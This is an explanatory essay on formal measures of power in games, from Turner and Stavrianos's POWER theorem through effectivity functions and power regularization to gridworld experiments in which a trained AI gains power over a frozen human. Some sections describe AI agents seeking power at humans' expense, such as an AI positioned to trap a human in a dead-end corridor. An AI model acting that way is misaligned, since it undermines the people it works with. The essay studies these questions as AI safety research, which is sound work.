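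Stavrianos proved a more general result about influence in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT* (2021). A player's IMPACT is how far their choice shifts the expected value of some outcome, and the variances of all the players' IMPACTs can't add up to more than the variance of the outcome. If ten people toss fair coins and the outcome is the number of heads, each contributes 0.25 to a total variance of 2.5. If they win whenever the number of heads is odd, no single coin changes the probability of winning, so each person's IMPACT is zero. The bound doesn't require opposed goals, but it limits only how much of the outcome's variation the players can account for between them, not how much reward each could get. Stavrianos conjectured a connection with power scarcity but didn't prove it.

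### When rewards are identical

Games in which all players receive the same reward in every outcome are the opposite extreme from constant-sum games. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that total POWER in these games equals the sum of each player's best-case POWER, which is the POWER a player would have if everyone else did exactly what that player wanted.

A small coordination game shows that the conjecture is false for some strategy profiles, including some equilibria. Two players each choose A or B. Both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. Each player's best-case POWER is 2, so the conjectured total is 4.

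If both choose A, each player's POWER is 2, as conjectured. If both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone, so this is also an equilibrium. But a player whose partner chooses B can get at most 1, so total POWER is 2, half the conjectured figure. In the mixed equilibrium, each player chooses A with probability 1/3. Both actions then have an expected reward of 2/3, so total POWER is 4/3.

The conjecture holds if the players settle on the best outcome. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* notes that a game with common interests always has a strategy profile that is best for everyone, and that this profile must be an equilibrium. But the players still have to find it, and two people with identical goals can each have little POWER because each expects the other to do the wrong thing. Neither could fix this by taking power from the other.

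### Whether the theorem is obvious

A researcher who posts as adamShimi wrote that the theorem underwhelmed him. It seemed to him to formalize something "pretty obvious", that playing a constant-sum game better leaves the other players less able to get what they want.

Turner agreed that the conclusion was intuitive, but he was excited to be able to prove it using a notion of power that mirrored the one in his single-agent theorems. He had long thought that if people's goals are unaligned, one person's gain in power must eventually mean a loss for others. Stavrianos added that the constant-sum case was meant as one end of a more general relationship between the scarcity of power and the similarity of players' goals. He argued that if that relationship held, an AI whose goals were merely unrelated to human goals would have a reason to compete with people for power.

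After rereading the theorem, adamShimi suggested that Turner had expected a constant total because he pictured POWER as something like whether a player will win. POWER instead measures how well each player could do if the others kept their strategies fixed, so the total can exceed c. adamShimi had missed this point the first time and became a bit more excited about the formalism, but still thought the post had barely mentioned its main application.

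The inequality was also less new than the exchange suggests. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a paper on a software framework for training agents to play games, defines NashConv as the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response. In a constant-sum game with known goals, NashConv is exactly total POWER minus c. For two-player zero-sum games, *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) calls the sum of the two best-response values exploitability, and notes that researchers widely use it to measure distance from equilibrium because it is never negative and is zero only at equilibrium. Stavrianos and Turner mainly added the connection between this quantity and POWER.

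The theorem implies that the players of a constant-sum game have more total POWER when they play badly, although bad play can't make them all better off. This bothered another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, who proposed measuring "useful power", a player's share of the total. Turner replied that turning a varying quantity into a constant one would be misleading, and that intuitions about power might be wrong here, but Kokotajlo was not persuaded. His measure has a technical problem too, because the shares are undefined at the equilibrium of matching pennies, where total POWER is zero. But he was right that high POWER in this sense may reflect only the other players' incompetence.

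### One-shot play and known strategies

Calculating a player's POWER requires knowing what the other players will do, which, as adamShimi observed, creates a new and complex problem of inferring strategies. Upstream's POWER is 4 if Downstream trades and 1 if it doesn't, and the definition doesn't specify which to use. Assuming equilibrium helps in the dam game, which has only one equilibrium, but leaves three possible answers in the coordination game. It also makes POWER less informative, because a player's POWER at equilibrium is just their expected reward, as Stavrianos notes in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*.

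One-shot play is a more serious limitation for predicting power-seeking. Building the dam doesn't increase Upstream's POWER. Against a Downstream that trades, Upstream's POWER is 4 whether or not it builds, because the maximum already covers building. In an MDP, an agent seeks power by moving to a state from which it can do more, but a one-shot game has no later state in which Upstream owns a dam. Turner thought the definition should extend naturally to multi-step games, and later gridworld experiments used a sequential definition for two agents.

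The definition also doesn't account for who commits first. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Turner describes a driver who bullies the other into swerving by convincingly threatening to tear off his own steering wheel. He called this a kind of power over other reasoners and set it aside as out of scope. If a profile has the second driver swerve, the first driver's POWER is high, but it would be just as high if the second driver were simply timid, so POWER doesn't capture the effect of the threat. Measuring what the first driver gains by moving first requires a commitment value.

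Turner has since added a warning to the copy of the post on his website. He now considers it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying an AI's goals, because in training a reward signal often acts more like a learning rate for each piece of data. The theorem still holds for players who maximise r\_i, but a system trained with r\_i as its reward signal doesn't necessarily maximise it, so the theorem may not describe that system's behaviour.

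### Measuring how aligned players are

To connect the two extremes, Stavrianos and Turner needed a number for how aligned the players of an arbitrary game are. Turner asked for one in a public question, *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*. He wanted it to be lowest for constant-sum games, highest for games with identical rewards, and unchanged when a player's payoffs are rescaled. He also thought it need not be symmetric, since one player may care about another who doesn't care back.

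The simplest suggestion was the correlation between the players' payoffs. This is −1 in matching pennies, 1 in the coordination game and, with all four cells weighted equally, about −0.28 in the dam game. But correlation is symmetric between the players, and it gives outcomes that no sensible player would bring about as much weight as the ones that matter.

Stavrianos's own candidate for an alignment score is the highest total reward the players can reach together minus the total they would have if each could get their personal best at the same time. In the coordination game the score is 4 − 4 = 0, which indicates full alignment. In the dam game it is 6 − 7 = −1, and in matching pennies it is 0 − 2 = −2. Rescaling one player's payoffs changes the score, and Stavrianos did not find the inequality he had hoped would link it to power scarcity. No such inequality could determine total POWER from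 the game alone, because the coordination game has the same alignment score in every equilibrium, while total POWER can be 4, 2 or 4/3 depending on which equilibrium the players are in.

Another approach divides a game into parts instead of scoring it. *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) cites a result that every game in this form splits uniquely into a potential game, in which the players' interests are aligned, and a harmonic game, in which they are opposed. This sense of "aligned" is too broad for measuring power scarcity. In a potential game, a single function tracks what each player gains by switching strategies. The standard prisoner's dilemma meets this definition, even though each player does best by betraying the other.

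Some people who replied to Turner doubted the question itself. One pointed out that a game in which every outcome gives both players the same fixed payoff is both constant-sum and common-payoff, so it would have to be at both ends of the scale.

Vanessa Kosoy's answer, which Turner accepted, scores a player's behaviour in a particular outcome. It holds A's strategy fixed and measures how aligned B is with A by where A's expected reward falls between the least and the most that B could have given A. The score is 0 at the bottom of that range and 1 at the top. It is undefined if B's choice makes no difference to A, as at the equilibrium of matching pennies. Kosoy suggested avoiding this by letting B choose after seeing A's strategy.

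B's goals affect the alignment score only through an assumption about how B behaves, for example that B plays a best response. In the dam game, Downstream's best response to an open river gives Upstream 3 when Downstream could have given it 0, so Downstream's alignment with Upstream is 1. Downstream's best response to a dam gives Upstream 1 when Downstream could have given it 4, so the alignment is 0. Downstream's payoffs are the same in both calculations, and only Upstream's action differs.

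## Guarantees, equilibrium and commitment as rival measures of power

POWER does not specify how the other players behave, whereas a player's guaranteed value, equilibrium value and commitment value each assume a particular kind of behavior. These values can differ greatly, even for one player with one known goal.

In the game below, A chooses the row and B chooses the column. A's payoff comes first.

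| | B plays L | B plays R |
|---|---|---|
| A plays U | 4, 0 | 0, 1 |
| A plays D | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |

A prefers U against L and D against R. B prefers R against U and L against D, so in every cell one of them would rather have chosen the other action.

### Five values for the same player

A's highest possible payoff is 4, which it gets only if it plays U and B plays L. That outcome gives B nothing, so B would have to be generous, careless or under orders to play L.

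Suppose B plays L 90% of the time. U then gives A 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6, and D gives 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, so A can get at most 3.6. This is POWER against a fixed strategy, for a single goal. It assumes that B keeps playing this way while A exploits it, even though B averages only 0.1 and could get 1 by always playing R.

Now suppose A commits to its move first and B sees it. If A commits to U, B responds with R and A gets 0. If A commits to D, B responds with L and A gets 3. A's commitment value is therefore 3 if it must commit to a single action. Games with this order of play are called Stackelberg games. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Dependent Strategies* (Newman, Gerding and colleagues, 2026) describes them as having a leader who moves first and followers whose moves depend on the leader's.

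A can do better still by committing to play U with probability p, where B knows p but can't see which action A draws. B gets 1 − p from L and p from R, so it plays L as long as p is below 1/2. A then gets 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p, which can be as close to 3.5 as A likes. Both figures assume that B believes the commitment, and B has reason to doubt it, because once B has settled on L, A would rather play U.

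If the two players choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is mixed. Suppose A plays U with probability p. B is willing to randomise only if L and R give it the same expected payoff, which requires 1 − p = p, so p is 1/2. If B plays L with probability q, A is indifferent when 4q = 3q + (1 − q), so q is also 1/2. A's equilibrium value is 2. This assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs and expects the other to randomise with these probabilities.

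Finally, A can guarantee itself 1 by playing D. Playing U with probability p doesn't help, because A would then get only 1 − p if B played R. Calculating the guaranteed value requires no knowledge of B's goals, but the value can be too pessimistic, because B would hold A to 1 by playing R against D, which gives B 0 when it could have had 1.

Suppose A now finds a way to make the top left cell worth 5 instead of 4, and B knows it.

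| Measure | What it assumes about B | A's value | A's value with the larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | B does whatever suits A | 4 | 5 |
| Value against a habit | B plays L 90% of the time regardless | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Commitment value (single action) | B sees A's move and plays a best response | 3 | 3 |
| Equilibrium value | B plays a best response to what it expects of A | 2 | 5/3 |
| Guaranteed value | B may do anything | 1 | 1 |

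A's equilibrium value falls because the larger prize makes B steer away from it. A is now indifferent when 5q = 3q + (1 − q), so B plays L only a third of the time. The larger prize therefore increases A's power, leaves it unchanged or reduces it, depending on the measure, even though A's situation is the same in each case.

### Averaging over goals

Each of these values is for one goal, but one can average them over a goal distribution, as with POWER.

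Suppose A's four payoffs are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, while B's stay as they are in the table. A's best case is the highest of the four draws, which averages 4/5. If A commits to a single action, B still answers U with R and D with L, so A chooses between two cells and averages 2/3. Against B's 90% habit, A averages about 0.65. Commitment is now slightly better for A than facing the habit, whereas under the original goal commitment gave A 3 and facing the habit gave A 3.6.

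If A may randomise, its guaranteed value averages 1/2, the same as an agent with no choices would get. This is because swapping the two players' positions and replacing every payoff x with 1 − x turns a game with guaranteed value v into an equally likely game with guaranteed value 1 − v.

The equilibrium value can't be averaged in the same way without a rule for choosing among equilibria. For a quarter of goals, A prefers D against L and U against R, so the top right and bottom left cells are both equilibria, and there is also a mixed one. The equilibrium calculation also requires B to know which goal A has drawn, which the habit and commitment calculations don't.

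### Several equilibria

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) gives an example in which the choice of equilibrium matters a great deal. Under the Treaty of Rome, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each in the Council of the European Economic Community, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. In the example, each country votes for an amount to spend on border protection. If no amount gets 12 votes, there is no decision, which every country considers worse than any agreement.

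Suppose France, Belgium and Luxembourg vote for 5 million, Italy and the Netherlands for 10 million, and Germany for 1 million. The leading amount, 5 million, has only 7 votes. If any one country changes its vote, no amount gets more than 11 votes, which is too few to pass. No country can gain by switching alone, so the deadlock is an equilibrium even though every country dislikes it.

If Italy and the Netherlands also vote for 5 million, that amount passes with 13 votes. This is also an equilibrium. France wants to spend exactly 5 million, so it gets its favourite outcome in this equilibrium and its least favourite in the other, even though the voting rules and everyone's preferences are the same in both. France therefore has more than one equilibrium value, and picking one requires an explanation of how the countries came to expect each other's votes.

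One possible assumption is that countries can make deals. An outcome is in the core if no group of players can replace it with something all its members prefer. The deadlock is not in the core, because France, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands have exactly 12 votes between them and could pass 5 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that 5 million is the only outcome in the core. In other games, the core is empty. If three people divide a pound by majority vote, two of them can always do better by cutting out the third.

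Making the players move in turn doesn't always determine A's payoff either. If B moves first in the game above and A sees the move, A will answer L with U and R with D. B gets 0 both ways, so it has no reason to prefer L or R, and A gets 4 or 1 depending on which B chooses.

### What a coalition can force

An older theory of power does not rely on predicting behaviour. It starts from a game form, which Miller (2007) defines in *Power in Game Forms* as a game without any information about the players' preferences. A game form is just a rule that assigns an outcome to each combination of the players' strategies. Miller considers this the right way to represent voting procedures, constitutions and other power relationships.

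Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced effectivity functions in 1982 to study voting in committees. An effectivity function lists, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes it can force. If a set is on the list, the coalition can ensure that the outcome is in that set, though it may not be able to choose which outcome in the set occurs.

The usual version, called α-effectivity, puts X on the list for coalition C if

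there is a joint strategy for C such that, for every joint strategy of the other players, the outcome is in X.

In the Treaty of Rome game, no country can force anything on its own. France, Germany and Italy together can force any amount on a proposal from the Commission. Luxembourg adds nothing to any coalition, because it has one vote and every other country has an even number, so a coalition that reaches the required 12 votes with Luxembourg also reaches 12 without it. For proposals that did not come from the Commission, the treaty also required votes from at least four countries. Luxembourg's vote was then useful because it could be the fourth country alongside France, Germany and Italy.

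The power to force outcomes can differ sharply from the power an agent has given what everyone else is doing. In another vote from the same source, four countries with 11 votes between them vote to spend nothing, Italy votes for 10 million and Belgium for 2 million. Belgium can turn deadlock into a decision by switching its vote to zero. Its effectivity function is still empty, because it could not force that decision if the other countries voted differently.

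The power to force outcomes is also scarce in every game, whether or not the players' goals conflict. If one coalition can force an outcome in X and a separate coalition can force an outcome in Y, then together they can force an outcome in both, so X and Y must overlap. For example, Tarsney's deferential friends can't each force their own favourite pizza, because the others could always insist on a different one.

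The β version reverses the order, so the coalition effectively moves last. X is on the list if, for every joint strategy of the others, the coalition has some reply that puts the outcome in X. In the game between A and B, A can α-force the row but nothing more precise. If A can see B's move, it can also force the outcome to be either top left or bottom right by answering L with U and R with D. A's guaranteed payoff is still only 1, because B can play R.

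Newman and colleagues study every order of play and show that a coalition whose members move later can force everything it could by moving earlier, and perhaps more. Yet when B played a best response, A did better by moving first, getting 3 instead of the equilibrium value of 2. Moving later gives a player information, which never hurts against opponents who may do anything, while moving first influences what the opponents do, which helps only if they have goals of their own and act on them.

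*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly 1999) builds a logic on α-effectivity. In the notation of *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, [C]φ means that coalition C can guarantee that φ is true. The scarcity law becomes an axiom: for coalitions C and D with no members in common, [C]φ and [D]ψ together imply [C ∪ D](φ and ψ). Researchers can use this Coalition Logic to prove claims about who can guarantee what, but it is too weak to express a Nash equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Saying that a player is making a best response requires holding the other players' actual strategies fixed, whereas [C]φ covers every strategy they could have used.

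### Cartesian frames and the agent's boundary

Effectivity functions assume a given list of players. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats the division between an agent and its environment as one of many ways to divide the same world. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a rule that determines which world results from each pair. It can be drawn as a table, with the agent's options as rows and the possible environments, which include other people, as columns.

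In a talk with the same title, Garrabrant (2020) defined a set of worlds S as ensurable if the agent has an option that leads to a world in S whatever the environment does, that is, if one row of the table lies entirely inside S. This is α-effectivity for a single player, with everything else in the world as the opposition.

In Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella. If it can't see the weather, it can ensure that it has an umbrella, but not that it has one exactly when it rains. If it can see the weather, it can ensure either. He then adds a third environment, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The agent can no longer ensure that it has an umbrella, only that it has an umbrella or the meteor strikes. Because the frame contains no probabilities, a single environment in which an outcome fails is enough to remove the guarantee, however improbable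 that environment is.

Garrabrant and his coauthors provide an operation called assuming, which deletes columns. If A assumes that B will play L, A's guarantee rises from 1 to 4. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) addresses cases between certainty and complete ignorance. It extends frames to many agents and defines a weaker notion, manageability, for what an agent can ensure if the others behave in particular ways with a given certainty. If B plays L 90% of the time, A can bring about the top left cell with 90% certainty by playing U.

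Another operation, internalizing, moves part of the environment into the agent. When B is in the environment, A's frame has two rows, and the better one guarantees A a payoff of 1. Moving B into a team with A gives a frame with a single column and four rows, one for each pair of actions. The team can ensure any cell, including the one that gives A a payoff of 4. The guarantee rises from 1 to 4 only because the modeller has drawn the agent's boundary differently.

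Which line is right depends on whether B would go along with the plan. The top left cell gives A 4 and B nothing, while the bottom left gives A 3 and B 1. The total is the same, so a team that served both members equally would have no reason to prefer the cell A wants. Saying that A is guaranteed 4 therefore assumes that B takes orders. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that frames describe an agent's options and not what it will or should do, so they can't settle whether B would go along. Garrabrant and colleagues raise the related question of how well a group can still act when some of its members have different values, and leave it for later work.

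Frames also treat commitment as a pure loss. Committing deletes rows, and an agent with fewer rows can never ensure more than it could before. If A gives up U, it can ensure only that the outcome is in the bottom row, and its guaranteed payoff stays at 1. But if B sees this and plays a best response, A gets 3 because it gave up U. Any measure based only on what an agent can ensure therefore misses this kind of power.

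### Power as the harm a partner could do

The measures so far describe how well a player can do for itself. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure one agent's power over another. They worry about teams in which one member could ruin the whole team's work by failing, turning hostile or acquiring new incentives.

Suppose all agents are following a set of policies π and the world is in state s. Li and Dennis define the power of agent j over agent i as

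One measure of power is agent i's expected reward if everyone follows π, minus i's expected reward if agent j takes the action that is worst for i for one step and then returns to π.

If A plays U and B plays L, B's power over A is 4 − 0 = 4. If A plays D instead, B's power over A is 3 − 1 = 2. An agent whose actions all hurt i by the same amount has no power over i, since i fares the same whichever action the agent chooses.

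They then have each agent maximise its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, where λ sets how much the agent dislikes being exposed. In a one-step, two-player game, this is the same as maximising (1 − λ) times the expected reward plus λ times the worst-case reward. If B is expected to play L, U is worth 4 − 4λ to A and D is worth 3 − 2λ, so A switches to D once λ exceeds 1/2. A's maximum is its value against a fixed strategy (4) at λ = 0 and its guaranteed value (1) at λ = 1. A modeller can use λ to choose a point between these two measures, which the five-value table presents as rivals.

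The agents apply the penalty in every state, including states reached only after someone has misbehaved. Li and Dennis point out that otherwise a team that had just been betrayed once would stop guarding against another betrayal.

Li and Dennis prove that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium in which all the agents make the best trade-off between reward and exposure. Nash's theorem doesn't apply directly, because the penalty makes payoffs depend on the strategies themselves. To solve this, they construct a second game in which, with a probability set by λ, an adversary takes over one of an agent's partners for a single step. The proof doesn't show that the equilibrium is unique, so the problem of choosing among equilibria remains.

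Sample-based power regularization (SBPR) occasionally replaces a partner's action with a harmful one during training, so the agent learns from experience. Power regularization via intrinsic motivation (PRIM) calculates the partner's power at every step and subtracts it from the agent's reward. PRIM needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different action, but it doesn't have to wait for rare harmful actions to occur.

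Both methods found the optimal actions in small games. The larger tests use a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make soup. One cook has onions and the other tomatoes, and a soup must contain only one ingredient. Each cook has a distant private pot, and they share a closer one in the middle. In the time allowed, they can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, or eight if both use their private pots. Using the shared pot is risky because the other cook can spoil the soup by adding the wrong ingredient.

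In a second version, called Explosion, mixing ingredients incurs a penalty of 100,000 points. The table gives averages over five training runs, with standard deviations for the power figures. λ was 0.25 in the soup kitchen and 0.0001 in Explosion.

| Test and training method | Task reward | Power over first agent | Power over second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, reward only | 104.9 | 217 ± 48 | 204 ± 26 |
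| Soup, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 ± 40 | 71 ± 14 |
| Soup, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 ± 9 | 77 ± 19 |
| Explosion, reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 ± 171,647 | 242,364 ± 182,484 |
| Explosion, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 ± 148,585 | 78,370 ± 156,414 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 ± 3 | 132 ± 41 |

In the soup kitchen, PRIM gave up about 10% of the reward and reduced the average power over the agents by about 60%. SBPR did nearly as well. The large standard deviations partly reflect which agent happened to use the shared pot. In Explosion, PRIM removed almost all of the danger for a similar loss of reward, while SBPR left about as much total power as ordinary training did. Harmful actions occurred in only one step out of 10,000, so SBPR agents rarely saw an explosion to learn from.

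Li and Dennis proved their theorem for agents with any mixture of goals, but in all the Overcooked tests both agents had the same reward. The experiments show that agents can learn to rely less on a partner who might fail. They don't test whether the method restrains agents with different goals, or whether it protects against a partner who misbehaves for more than one step.

The definition also has the odd consequence that a partner already doing its worst has no power. If A plays U and B plays R, B's power over A is 0, but it would be 4 if B had been helping. Li and Dennis's measure is closer to a measure of dependence, meaning how much an agent stands to lose if its partner stops cooperating. A partner therefore has no power over an agent that has nothing to lose. When Li and Dennis removed a shortcut from PRIM, training became too slow for the agents to learn the game, so they made no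 soup and, by this measure, neither had any power over the other.

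## Gridworld experiments with a frozen human and a learning AI

In a gridworld, an agent can gain power over time, which it cannot do in Stavrianos and Turner's one-shot games. A gridworld is a board of cells on which an agent moves to a neighbouring cell or stays put, and some cells have more neighbours than others. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) put two agents on such boards, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI, and calculated each agent's POWER for every pair of positions.

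### The order of learning

Harris and simonsdsuo extended POWER to two agents by fixing the order in which the agents learn. They rejected the direct approach, which would use the agents' values at equilibrium, because a game can have several equilibria.

The human learns first. Meanwhile the AI follows a "seed policy" of moving at random, with every available move equally likely. The human learns the best policy for its reward function R\_H under those conditions, like a person alone in nature before anyone has built the AI. The experimenters then freeze the human's policy, π\_H, and give the AI a reward function R\_A. The AI learns π\_A, its best response to π\_H. Repeating this for many pairs of reward functions, drawn from a joint goal distribution, gives

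POWER\_H(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over (R\_H, R\_A) of [V\_H(s | π\_H, π\_A) − R\_H(s)]

POWER\_A(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over (R\_H, R\_A) of [V\_A(s | π\_H, π\_A) − R\_A(s)].

V\_H and V\_A are the human's and the AI's expected discounted rewards from state s when they follow these two policies. A state is a pair of positions, and both agents move at the same time.

The justification for this order is the difference in speed. Humans learn much faster than evolution works, so nature seems to stand still while a person learns. A powerful AI would presumably learn much faster than a human, so the human would seem to stand still to the AI.

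Each agent treats the other as part of its environment, but only the AI models the other accurately. The human learned to act alongside a random walker, but the first formula scores the human alongside an AI that moves with a purpose.

The AI's formula is therefore a multi-step version of POWER against a fixed strategy. The human's formula contains no maximum over the human's possible responses to the trained AI, so it measures how well the human's old policy works in the new conditions. Harris and simonsdsuo acknowledge that this loosens the original definition, which considered only optimal values.

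In a small example game, the human chooses U or D while the AI chooses L or R. With U, the human gets 5 against L and 0 against R. With D, it gets 3 against L and 1 against R. The AI prefers R against U and L against D. Against a random AI, U is worth 2.5 to the human and D is worth 2, so the human learns U. The AI then learns R, and the human gets 0. Playing D would have guaranteed the human at least 1, so for this goal its score is lower than its guaranteed value. A low POWER figure for the human in these experiments may mean that it has few options, or only that it learned a policy that does badly against the trained AI.

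### Nine cells

The smallest board is a 3×3 grid. The agents can pass through each other and share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 states. Each agent's rewards are independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, one for each state.

In one set of runs the two agents always have the same reward function. They receive the same rewards at the same moments, so by definition their POWER is identical in every state and the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's is 1. The human has slightly more POWER when the AI is in the centre and the human in a corner (0.9206) than when they swap places (0.9139). The AI makes better use of the extra options in the centre because it knows what the human will do and can choose its own moves to fit, whereas the human chooses as if the AI were moving at random.

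In another set of experiments, the agents' reward functions are independent. The human now has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. The AI also has more POWER in the centre, but the human's position has almost no effect on the AI's POWER. Across the 81 states, the two agents' POWER has a correlation of about −0.5. The agents' goals are unrelated, yet the positions that are good for one tend to be bad for the other, which Harris and simonsdsuo call "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

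A further experiment tested how similar the goals must be for the conflict to disappear. The two agents received identical reward functions with probability β and independent ones with probability 1 − β, so the correlation between their rewards was β. The correlation between their POWER reached zero when β was about 0.2.

At β = 0.2, one AI in five wants exactly what the human wants and the other four want something unrelated, which is different from every AI caring a little about what the human wants. Each state's POWER in the mixture is β times its POWER with identical goals plus (1 − β) times its POWER with independent goals, so the threshold follows from the two extreme cases. Harris and simonsdsuo warn that another way of mixing goals would give a different curve. They also point out that correlation is a poor measure of alignment in general, because an AI's highest rewards could coincide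 with the human's lowest while the overall correlation stayed high.

### Why unrelated goals conflict

Harris and simonsdsuo found it remarkable that the conflict appeared on such a small board, between agents that could not touch each other. It arose largely because, as they mention in a note, each reward belongs to a pair of positions, so what each agent receives depends on where the other is standing. When the AI moves to another cell, the human faces a completely new set of rewards.

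The consequences are easiest to calculate for agents that care only about the next step. This calculation is not in the posts, but it follows from their definitions. Suppose the human has two moves. If the AI can't move, the human picks the larger of two rewards, which averages 2/3. If the AI has two moves, each of the human's moves leads to one of two rewards, depending on where the AI goes. The human expects the AI to move at random, so it picks the move with the higher average reward. That average has an expected value of 37/60, or about 0.62.

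The trained AI chooses its moves by a goal unrelated to the human's, so on average the human does exactly as well as it would beside the random walker. The AI knows the human's move in advance, so it gets the highest reward available to it. That reward averages 1/2 when the AI has one move and 2/3 when it has two, however many moves the human has.

Giving the AI a second move therefore raises its POWER and lowers the human's. On the 3×3 grid, the same calculation gives a correlation of about −0.6. The human has less POWER when the AI has more options only because the AI is harder to predict, and an object moving at random would have the same effect. The AI's training has not reduced the human's POWER.

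If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell and the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other, so they would have no conflict. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own cell. Since the 81 states include every pairing of cells, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's would be exactly zero.

This undercuts the claim that two such agents will compete on average. The correlation compares how the agents rank positions. It doesn't measure how much the human loses when the AI starts to optimise, because subtracting the same amount from the human's POWER in every state would leave the correlation unchanged. When the agents look further ahead, training the AI can cause the human real losses, because the human's long plans still assume that the AI moves at random. To find those losses, an experimenter would have to compare the human's results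 before and after training.

### The maze

The larger board is a maze of 31 cells with corridors, junctions and dead ends. It has 961 states when the agents can overlap. Harris and simonsdsuo also ran a version with a no-overlap rule, which leaves 930 states and lets an agent block a corridor by standing in it. The agents' goals were independent throughout.

The experiments used two discount factors. At γ = 0.1, a reward two steps away counts for a tenth as much as one on the next step. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight only when it is about 70 steps away. The table gives the correlation between the two agents' POWER.

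| | Agents can overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

For short-sighted agents, the no-overlap rule reduces the conflict. Harris and simonsdsuo compare two states in which the human stands in the same place. The AI is either next to the human in a corridor or further away at a junction, where it has more moves. When the agents can overlap, the human's POWER is 0.680 with the AI in the corridor and 0.653 with it at the junction. The next-step calculation gives similar values for a human with four moves, about 0.67 when the AI has three moves and 0.65 when it has four.

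Under the no-overlap rule, the order reverses. The human's POWER is 0.640 with the AI beside it, because the AI is in the way, and 0.651 with the AI at the junction. The AI also loses POWER when the two are adjacent, so the agents' rankings of the states become more alike and the correlation moves towards zero. Harris and simonsdsuo describe this as collaboration, but the rankings become more alike because both agents have less POWER in the same states, and neither has to do anything for the other.

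Far-sighted agents show the opposite effect because of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. The AI has the most POWER when the human is inside the corridor and the AI is close enough to block the exit, and the human has little POWER in those states. The experimenters noticed this pattern appear quite abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9 as they tried different discount rates.

To block the corridor, the AI has to stand at the exit and give up its own freedom to roam. In reply to a reader, Harris noted that the AI's POWER reflects the value of being *able* to trap the human, and that in this case the AI still favours keeping its own options open over trapping them.

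The joint rewards probably explain part of the AI's gain here too, because the AI's reward depends on where the human is, and blocking gives it some control over that. An AI that cared only about its own cell would gain from a trapped human mainly by having a clear path. Still, the corridor is better evidence of conflict than the 3×3 grid, because one agent can take away the other's moves. It is also close to Turner and colleagues' conjecture about far-sighted agents gaining at others' expense.

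This example is only one corridor in one maze, however. Harris and simonsdsuo say they based their conclusions on "anecdotal examples" rather than "a systematic investigation", and they reported only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They expected misalignment by default to be robust but said they could be wrong. They also suggested trying sparser rewards, since drawing a reward uniformly for every state is unlike most real-world goals.

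The random seed policy also needs testing. In early trials that weren't published in detail, the seed policy affected the results fairly strongly. The trained AI tended to exploit a human more easily if the human had learned beside an AI with a deterministic policy rather than a random one. This makes sense, because a random partner visits many states and gives the human a reason to prepare for them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) includes, as one design option, a more suspicious human who expects the robot to take the worst action that its commitments don't rule out.

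### A human who could relearn

The frozen human reacts to the AI's position because its policy depends on the whole state. But when it sees the AI at the entrance to the corridor, it acts as if the AI will soon wander off, and it keeps doing so no matter how many times the AI stays put.

A person who had been trapped once might keep out of the corridor or leave it sooner. Such relearning would make it rarer for the human to be too deep inside to get out in time, and so would make the AI's ability to block the exit less useful. It would not help a human already in that position, and the published figures don't separate that unavoidable loss from the loss due to the human's false belief.

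The argument from speed doesn't justify leaving this out. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) says that when one player learns quickly and the other slowly but steadily, the slow player is "quasi-static" to the fast one, just as Harris and simonsdsuo assume. But to the slow player, the fast player always seems to have finished responding. The slow player can therefore learn how the fast one responds and choose with that in mind, which makes the slow player the leader.

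*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) applies this to companies whose algorithms adapt faster than the people they deal with. Its example is ride-sharing drivers who exploit the pricing algorithm's speed by logging off together, waiting for it to detect a shortage and raise fares, and then logging back on. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the losses and learning rules, a company that updates faster than its users ends up at the equilibrium in which the users lead. In a standard classification problem, both sides prefer that outcome to the one in which the company leads.

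In the small game above, a human who anticipates the AI's response plays D. The AI then plays L, and the human gets 3 instead of 0. In general, a human who knows how the AI will respond can do at least as well as the frozen human, because the frozen policy is still available (leaving aside cases where the AI is indifferent between responses). The most the human can get this way is its commitment value. To predict the AI's response, the human needs to know something about the AI's goal or to have seen enough of its responses.

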